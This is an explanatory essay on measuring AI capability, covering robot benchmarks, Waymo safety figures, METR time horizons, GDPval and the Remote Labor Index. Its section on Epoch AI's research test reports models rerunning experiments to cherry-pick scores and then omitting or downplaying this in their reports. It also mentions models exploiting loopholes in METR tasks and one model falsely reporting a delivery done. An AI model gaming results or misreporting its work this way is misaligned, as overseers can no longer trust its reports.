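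A robot that is autonomous 92% of the time needs a person for nearly five minutes in every hour. If calls for help never overlapped, one person could look after about twelve robots, and that might be a good business. Figure's test would have counted each safety intervention as a failure, so the 92% and the 56% measure different things, and the higher number does not show that the robot is better.

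Each new job also takes preparation. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt Physical Intelligence's models. A company records demonstrations and trains a model on them. It then tries the model out on its robot, and wherever the robot fails, that guides the next round of recording. The robot maker Almond repeated this cycle for four days before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers for its own assembly. Four days is quick, but a new employee could probably learn the job in an hour.

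Plans for home robots also include human help. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that 1X advertises its NEO robot at $20,000 with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise anything unfamiliar or complicated.

### Videos and independent tests

A video can show that a robot did something once. After an earlier Figure demonstration showed a robot unloading plastic tableware, Zhao asked why there was no glass. Adcock answered with a video of the robot handling glasses, but viewers still couldn't tell how many attempts came before it. Physical Intelligence's October announcement includes a video of a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. This was a real commercial job, but the video runs at double speed and doesn't show how often the machine spills its load.

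Researchers outside the robot companies have built tests that others can repeat. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) uses inexpensive robots in a light box, a small enclosure that keeps the lighting constant, with tasks such as putting bread on a plate, folding a towel and opening a toy-sized oven. It ran seven models through more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. ACT, an imitation-learning method that Zhao helped to create, succeeded in 18% of attempts under familiar conditions and 8% under changed ones. Later systems in the same line fold laundry almost perfectly, which shows how much a result depends on the robot and the set-up. Because ACT is an old method and was tested on a cheap robot, its low score doesn't show what Figure's machines can do.

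*How VLAs (Really) Work* examined the model that won a 2025 contest on 50 simulated household tasks, including cleaning, storing and cooking. Success rates were so low that the researchers mainly used a score that gives credit for completing part of a task.

### A chatbot in charge of a small robot

A robot may fail at a chore because it plans badly or because it grips badly. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests planning separately, using tasks that don't require hands. Researchers at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, put general chatbot-type models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray, and asked it to deliver butter in a home. The models chose among simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message. Three people then steered the same robot through a web interface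 without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the front door and find the parcels | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in hops of at most four metres | 20% | 100% |
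| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. Most failures came from misunderstanding space or people. Models plotted straight lines to the kitchen, through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the wrong way while trying to get a better look at a bag, wrote that it was lost, and gave up. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later. Gemini ER 1.5, a version Google DeepMind trained to reason about the physical world for robots, scored 27%.

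So planning can fail even when movement is easy. But Sharrock and colleagues think chores such as folding clothes are limited mainly by movement, because Figure was using a planning model far smaller than the leading ones and its demonstrations didn't seem to need a more capable one. Figure's later test fits that view, since the lowest score was for tidying toys, which needs many separate grasps but no complicated plan.

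Each model tried each task only five times. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score much higher. 极客公园 writes that GPT-6 has raised some robot developers' expectations because it can try an unfamiliar task, identify what went wrong and correct itself. This is the developers' opinion, and testing it would require repeating a benchmark like Butter-Bench.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the clearest case of a machine doing a physical job at scale and better than people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same areas over the same period. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

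The 82% corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, since Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,030 over the same distance. These numbers are too large for chance to explain the difference. There is much less data on fatal crashes. Americans have one roughly every 80 to 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record doesn't show how they would do on an unmapped farm track in the snow.

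Driving is also easier to automate than housework because a car has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them, and many bend, slip or break. Roads also vary less than homes, as Marcus told Musk. Waymo's taxis are evidence that a physical task can be automated with enough data and engineering, but they are not much evidence of generality, since the same system cannot unload shopping from the car.

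### Moravec's paradox and LeCun's argument

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but struggled to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This pattern, in which things that are easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that people underrate skills they use without thinking. A person can explain how to solve an equation but not how to pick up a wet plate, so programmers had no rules to copy for physical skills.

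Modern systems learn from examples, so they don't need explicit rules. But examples of everyday physical tasks, such as picking up a towel, are scarce because people do these tasks without effort and mostly write down what they find difficult.

Robots move well where people have arranged the surroundings for them, but they have difficulty with things nobody has arranged, such as a duvet. Salvador cites a count of five million industrial robots working worldwide in 2025, many of them doing things people could not do as quickly or precisely. One of Figure's earlier humanoids spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW put up extra barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the robot.

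Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks the paradox exposes a fault in today's leading systems. In a July 2026 talk, covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor readings. He argued that this is why there are no domestic robots or level-five cars, which could drive anywhere without human help, and why machines still can't do what a ten-year-old can. He has often added that a teenager learns to drive in hours, while car companies have millions of hours of recorded driving.

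Training on images and text from the web appears to give robots some useful knowledge of unfamiliar objects. Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some data from another laboratory. The company concluded that the rest probably came from training on web images and text. The 2025 chatbots tested in Butter-Bench could usually find the parcels from camera pictures.

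Waymo's record is a weaker reply to LeCun than it looks. It shows that his standard for cars is very high, since a taxi can be safer than human drivers and still fall short of level five, but it is little evidence about language models, which he was criticising. A fair objection to his comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in hours is that the teenager has already had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. That objection also supports his larger point, because the practice came from physical experience and not from text.

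The two companies' latest models partly support each side. Helix 2.5 started from random settings and learned from recordings of people, whereas its predecessor used a pretrained vision-language model. That fits LeCun's belief that text is not the main ingredient, although Figure got its gains by adding data, which is also how companies improved language models. π0.7 includes a small "world model" that generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of each step. This fits LeCun's long-standing argument that machines need to predict the state of the world, but π0.7 also draws on language training. On present evidence, what a model learns from text and pictures partly carries over to physical work, and a high score on a cognitive battery is a poor guide to how much of it carries over.

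### How fast the gap is closing

Progress since early 2025 has been quick. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though not always on the first try. A year later π0.7 could attempt to use an appliance without demonstrations. In March 2026 the company gave its models a longer memory, which let them do tasks lasting more than ten minutes, according to its published list of research. Figure's Helix 02 learned its chores in the same places where it later did them. Its successor, Helix 2.5, needed half as much task-specific data to reach a similar success rate.

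Some developers expect the pace to increase. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said that once a model starts to combine skills in new ways, its abilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data", BusinessGhana reports. Figure claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. It trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change.

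That is a good fit, but it describes prediction error, not finished chores. A small improvement in predicted movements might help the robot fold many more towels, or almost no more. The 9% and 56% success rates come from a model that had no Index data and one that had plenty, so they don't show how much the next doubling would help.

There is also no good way to measure robots' progress over time. METR can plot the growth of AI time horizons because it scores each new model on the same scale. Robot companies tend to change the test when they change the model, and Figure has only one set of results from its 30 homes.

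The history of self-driving cars suggests how long it can take to get from a demonstration to practical use. Brooks, the roboticist who argued that intelligence needs a body, recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. People began to think of such cars as practical only after a 2007 contest in the United States, and Waymo's 270 million miles came almost two decades after that. Robots may not need as long, since developers now have far better learning methods and far more money, but a robot that makes two beds out of three is about as far from being a housekeeper as the 1987 car was from being a taxi service.

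To cut its robots' failure rate from 44% to 1%, Figure would have to halve it between five and six times. How long that would take is harder to estimate. If each halving took a year, the robots would reach 1% in early 2032, and if each took six months, they would reach it in the middle of 2029. Both dates would apply to only three chores.

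## Measuring longer and longer tasks

Robot companies have no common scale for their progress, but developers of AI agents (models that use software tools to work through multi-step tasks) have had one since March 2025, when METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People often cite it to argue that AI will soon be able to do projects lasting weeks. Whether the time horizon supports that claim depends on how METR calculates it and which tasks METR uses.

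### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of only the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

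METR then runs the AI agent six times on each of the same tasks and counts every run as a success or a failure, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Some tasks are scored on a scale, such as how much faster the agent makes a program run, and for those METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

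p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two values give a β of about 0.8, which is enough to draw the rest of the curve.

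| Length of task for a person | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Newer models have much longer horizons, but few managers would delegate payroll to one that gets it right half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute in the table is extrapolated from the curve rather than measured.

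The 50% figure is also an average, and the chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were in which group could get much better results than the average.

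The hours describe how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

### What the tasks have in common

Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The engineering blog emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with a precisely stated goal that a program can check. The people it hires generally get the same instructions as the agent and no further background. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

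This leaves out a large part of an ordinary working week, such as dealing with colleagues, handling changing instructions and producing work that no program can grade. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, with less reliable data. It found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would shrink to between about 1.4 and 3.4 minutes. Models have become better at reading screens since then, but METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across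 all economically valuable tasks. An accounts clerk's work involves a lot of screen-reading, so a software horizon is a poor guide to the accounting project, even apart from the project's length.

### Twenty-seven hours

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the leading model's 50% horizon for each year from 2022. The last row of the table adds the result Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026.

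| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | About 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, described the horizon as about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

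The growth in time horizons is much more certain than any single estimate. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long those would take people, and that the model had nearly exhausted the suite. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she called that much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original forecast, though METR got it from a different set of tasks.

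ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

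A doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, and compared that difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty for AI hardly increased from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the table overstates progress in 2024. Later gains do not have this problem, though nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, somewhere beyond 27 hours.

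Progress on work that requires judgement is harder to measure on this scale. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so perhaps a design can narrowly meet the standard and still not be worth using. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

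### Extending the line

If the horizon H₀ is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, it will reach H hours after

d × log₂(H / H₀)

months. With d at 3.6, the formula gives these dates, counting from 20 November 2026:

| Task | Human hours | Months until the 50% horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 40 | 2 | January 2027 |
| One working month | 160 | 9 | August 2027 |
| The six-week accounting project | 240 | 11 | October 2027 |
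| Three working months | 480 | 15 | February 2028 |

Many people make calculations like this one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called METR's measurement "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The dates are extrapolations, because METR has not tested agents on a body of tasks that take people a month. The formula gives a date for any H, even a thousand years. It assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and that a month-long task is harder than a week-long one in the same way that a four-hour task is harder than a one-hour one.

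The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If today's true horizon were 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, every date would move by a little over four months. But if the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and early 2025, a horizon of three working months would be 29 months away instead of 15. The dates also depend on the success rate required. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as the 80% one. If that ratio still held, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about nine months later than the 50% horizon, so an agent that succeeds at three-month projects 80% of the time would arrive around November 2028.

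There is already some evidence that real work doesn't follow the trend line. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal work with forecasters' estimates, which convert a model's overall benchmark score into a METR-style horizon. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

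A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If it were only a fixed handicap for messy work, real projects would trail the benchmark by 18 months, and the dates would be delayed without changing the trend. Slower growth would be more serious because the gap would keep widening. But Naam compared estimates with company data collected in another way, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI does acknowledge that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

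### Why no battery lasts for weeks

The obvious way to replace the extrapolation with a measurement is to build a battery of month-long tasks. Suppose it had fifty tasks of 160 hours, and three people did each one. That comes to

50 × 160 × 3 = 24,000 hours,

or about twelve years of work for one person. At $100 an hour it would cost $2.4 million, before anyone had paid for writing the tasks or running the AI systems. The calculation also assumes that everybody succeeds. METR uses only successful times, so if half the people failed or quit, it would need six people per task and the cost would be $4.8 million. That is affordable for a large AI company but a lot for a nonprofit.

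Hiring more people speeds up the work, but not enough to keep up with the time horizon. Fifty people could do the 24,000 hours in twelve weeks, but at the current pace the time horizon would grow by 70% in that time.

METR has already had trouble measuring longer tasks. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its suite from 14 to 31, but wrote that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). On 8 May, 99 days after enlarging the suite, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month before the notice, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon".

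When a suite has only a few long tasks, losing some of them can make the measurement unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published results. The estimate depended heavily on how METR handled suspect runs, in which the model appeared to exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. Discarding them removed the data for several long tasks. With those runs discarded, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. The upper end is more than five working years. METR said none of its figures for the model was a robust measurement.

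Grading gets harder as tasks grow. A program can confirm that a new accounting system's ledgers balance, but it takes an expert to judge whether the clerks will be able to use the system, or whether somebody made a sensible decision about an unwritten rule for late invoices. If an expert needed a day to review each of six attempts at each of the fifty tasks, grading one model would take 2,400 hours, or $240,000 at $100 an hour. Experts might also disagree, so a careful tester would want two opinions.

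### What a chain of short tasks does not test

Testing many short tasks would be cheaper than testing long ones, but the results might not predict performance on long tasks, because the parts of a long task, as METR defines it, depend on one another. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

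When parts depend on each other, the ability to recover from mistakes matters more than the rate at which they happen. Suppose a month-long project has 80 steps of two hours, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Its chance of success is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

If the agent later notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.5% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance becomes

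0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 67%.

A test of separate two-hour tasks measures the 95% but not the nine in ten, so two agents with the same score on short tasks could be forty times apart on a long one. Real projects are more forgiving than this because many mistakes do little harm, but the agents would still differ.

Workers also build up context over a long task. METR's human times are for newcomers, which makes sense for an afternoon's work, but someone in the fourth week of replacing an accounting system is no longer a newcomer. By then a good bookkeeper knows that one branch manager always sends figures late and that the 2019 records have two numbering schemes. Remembering such facts resembles the long-term storage that Hendrycks and colleagues score, but the bookkeeper also has to work out, without being told, which facts will matter later.

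Goals also change during long projects. In the third week the company may buy a competitor, and the new system then has to hold two sets of accounts. METR keeps its goals fixed so that a program can check the result. A fairly easy improvement would be to script a change halfway through and adjust the check to match, though an agent that has seen a few scripted surprises may learn to expect them.

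Other people are harder to include, and they also set the pace of the work. An agent may write code ten times faster than a person, but it still has to wait for the month to end or for an auditor to answer an email. If a project depends on colleagues and calendars and takes a person six weeks, it may take an AI nearly as long. The agent would have to keep track of the project through long periods of waiting, which METR has no reason to test in its suite.

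### Two projects that took eleven days

In 2026 AI agents completed two projects that would have taken people far longer than 27 hours. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, so an engineer who translated 500 lines a day would need more than four years.

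In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer-checkable proof has to spell out every step that human readers take for granted. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

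METR does not present the 27-hour horizon as a ceiling on what agents can do. If it were one, these projects would be hard to reconcile with it. Both projects could also be divided among many agents, so by METR's rule they may be closer to many medium-sized tasks than to one enormous task. Programmers can translate many files of a program separately, and mathematicians can do the same with many intermediate results in a proof. The division isn't perfect, because a badly chosen definition in the first days of a formal proof can cause trouble in hundreds of later steps, much like a poor choice of ledger codes.

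Both projects also had unusually good checks. Any difference in behavior between the new version of Bun and the old one was probably a mistake, and a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent could find its errors within minutes and try again. In the 80-step calculation, a good checker raises the share of mistakes the agent repairs, so such projects can succeed even if the agents are often wrong.

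The two successes are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so both reports come from people with an interest in the result, and a company is much more likely to publish a finished proof than an abandoned one. METR's measurements include failures. A person was also in charge of each project. Directing dozens of agents greatly increases how much one person can do, but it doesn't show that the agents could have run the project alone. A firm replacing its accounting system would still need somebody to lead the work.

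### A research problem without an answer key

Epoch AI tested what happens without that help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models the real research problem of inventing a better technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

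GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for that and excluded gains from chance. The model also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Results vary by chance, so this can make a useless method look good. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the true average. The models' working notes showed awareness of this, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A manager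 would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of delegating a long project.

Knowing the answer helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably encountered the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Even a model with the full text of the paper did not match the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

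*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome from a different test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. In both cases, the agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the work.

Epoch AI's test covers one problem and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The comparison also sets a high bar, because the human method was a published success, and for each such success other research teams spent months on ideas that didn't work and never wrote them up. Most human researchers with the same computing budget might also have failed to match it, but Epoch AI did not test any. To conclude that the models fell short of human level,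 a tester would also need to give the problem to several qualified people, which for a project this size brings back the expense of the human baseline.

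## Tests built from paid work

Building tests from paid work can reduce the cost of a human baseline, because a professional has already done the job and been paid for it. These tests also come closest to the best-known definition of AGI that an AI company has adopted. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

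That standard is demanding, since it excludes systems that need a manager to check every step and systems that only match human performance. It is also vague, because the charter doesn't explain how to measure "most". As with Nilsson's employment test, the result depends on the method of counting. Counting hours gives more weight to cleaners and drivers, while counting wages gives more to managers and software engineers.

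Morris and colleagues object that economic value may not capture every part of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence. They also match the standard in OpenAI's charter to their Exceptional grade, so a system they rate as Competent AGI would be two grades short of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

### Does the charter include physical work?

Read literally, the charter includes physical work. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include it because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but this is weak evidence. OpenAI had a robotics team when it adopted the charter in 2018, so the closure mainly shows the company's spending priorities three years later. A company might also stop building robots because it expects better models to make the job easier.

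OpenAI's language models are now among the best at directing machines. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 78 for GPT-6.2 Sol on AA-Robotics, an early test of how well language models can understand, plan and act in the real world. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.

The charter may matter less to OpenAI than it once did. Sam Altman, its chief executive, published new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The best guide to how OpenAI measures economically valuable work in practice is a test its own researchers built, which has no physical tasks.

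### GDPval and the 60% rule

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models do the work of well-paid professions. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, considering only those that were "predominantly digital". This gave them 44 occupations, whose members earn about $3 trillion a year.

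To decide which occupations were digital, they took the list of tasks for each one from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, label every task as digital or not. An occupation's digital share is

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where dᵢ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, and the weight wᵢ reflects how relevant, important and frequent the task is. The occupation qualified if D was at least 0.6.

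Suppose a building surveyor writes reports (weight 5), draws plans on a computer (weight 4) and inspects buildings (weight 3). The digital share is 9/12, or 75%, so the occupation qualifies. But the surveyor's inspections don't become test items, because the test contains only work that a person can do on a computer. The test therefore excludes mainly physical occupations and also the physical tasks in the occupations it includes. Even a sector made up largely of factories is represented only by people who work mostly on computers.

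Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real products of their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and a few take several weeks. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and the published results come from a subset of 220.

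The model receives everything it needs in one message and delivers the work once, so it can't ask the client a question or revise a draft after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. They say that in real jobs, working out what the task is often takes effort, and models did worse when they received less context. Reconciling one month's figures would suit this format, but replacing the whole accounting system would not, because much of that job is finding out what the clerks actually do.

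### Blind judges

To grade the work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals from the same occupation to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a person. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

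Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. GPT-5's rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files by rendering them as images and had it make several attempts and choose among them.

OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly up to that point, so newer ones probably score well above 47.6%, but public evidence is limited. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score. The software company Vellum lists recent results for a derived test, GDPval-AA v2, with 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. These points can be used to rank models but can't be converted into the share of tasks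 on which a model matches a professional.

### Projects that somebody had already bought

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety produced the work with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Scale AI says freelance work gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own because each project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product.

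The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $41 on average for a sample of past work. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including ring designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements, small video games and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and a few took over 100.

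Upwork divides its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of them and ended up with projects from 23 of the others. They excluded several kinds of work that a freelancer might do in an ordinary month.

| Excluded work | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Photographing a local event | The job must be fully remote |
| Work with the client | Tutoring | The agent works alone |
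| Work in a team | Project management | The agent works alone |
| Open-ended roles | A long-term contract | The project must have an end |
| Work on a client's live systems | Testing a client's website | The test has no live client |
| Work with delayed results | Improving a site's search ranking | Judges must be able to grade it at once |
| Work that judges can't view in a browser | Desktop software | The grading platform is a website |
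| Most legal work | Contracts | Personal information |
| Content writing | Articles | AI could already do many such projects |

All but the last two rows follow from the format, and some would also apply to a test of human freelancers. But the last row removes work that AI does well, so scores on the Remote Labor Index are lower than they would be on a random sample of remote jobs.

In the Remote Labor Index, three judges compare an AI agent's work on each project with a freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 passed four. Manus's six were cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

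Many failures were crude. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some products had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was a video that ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

The 2.5% result is still widely quoted, but it is badly out of date.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
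|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The middle two results appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the latest appears in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model, scores far higher than the others. Anthropic lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version.

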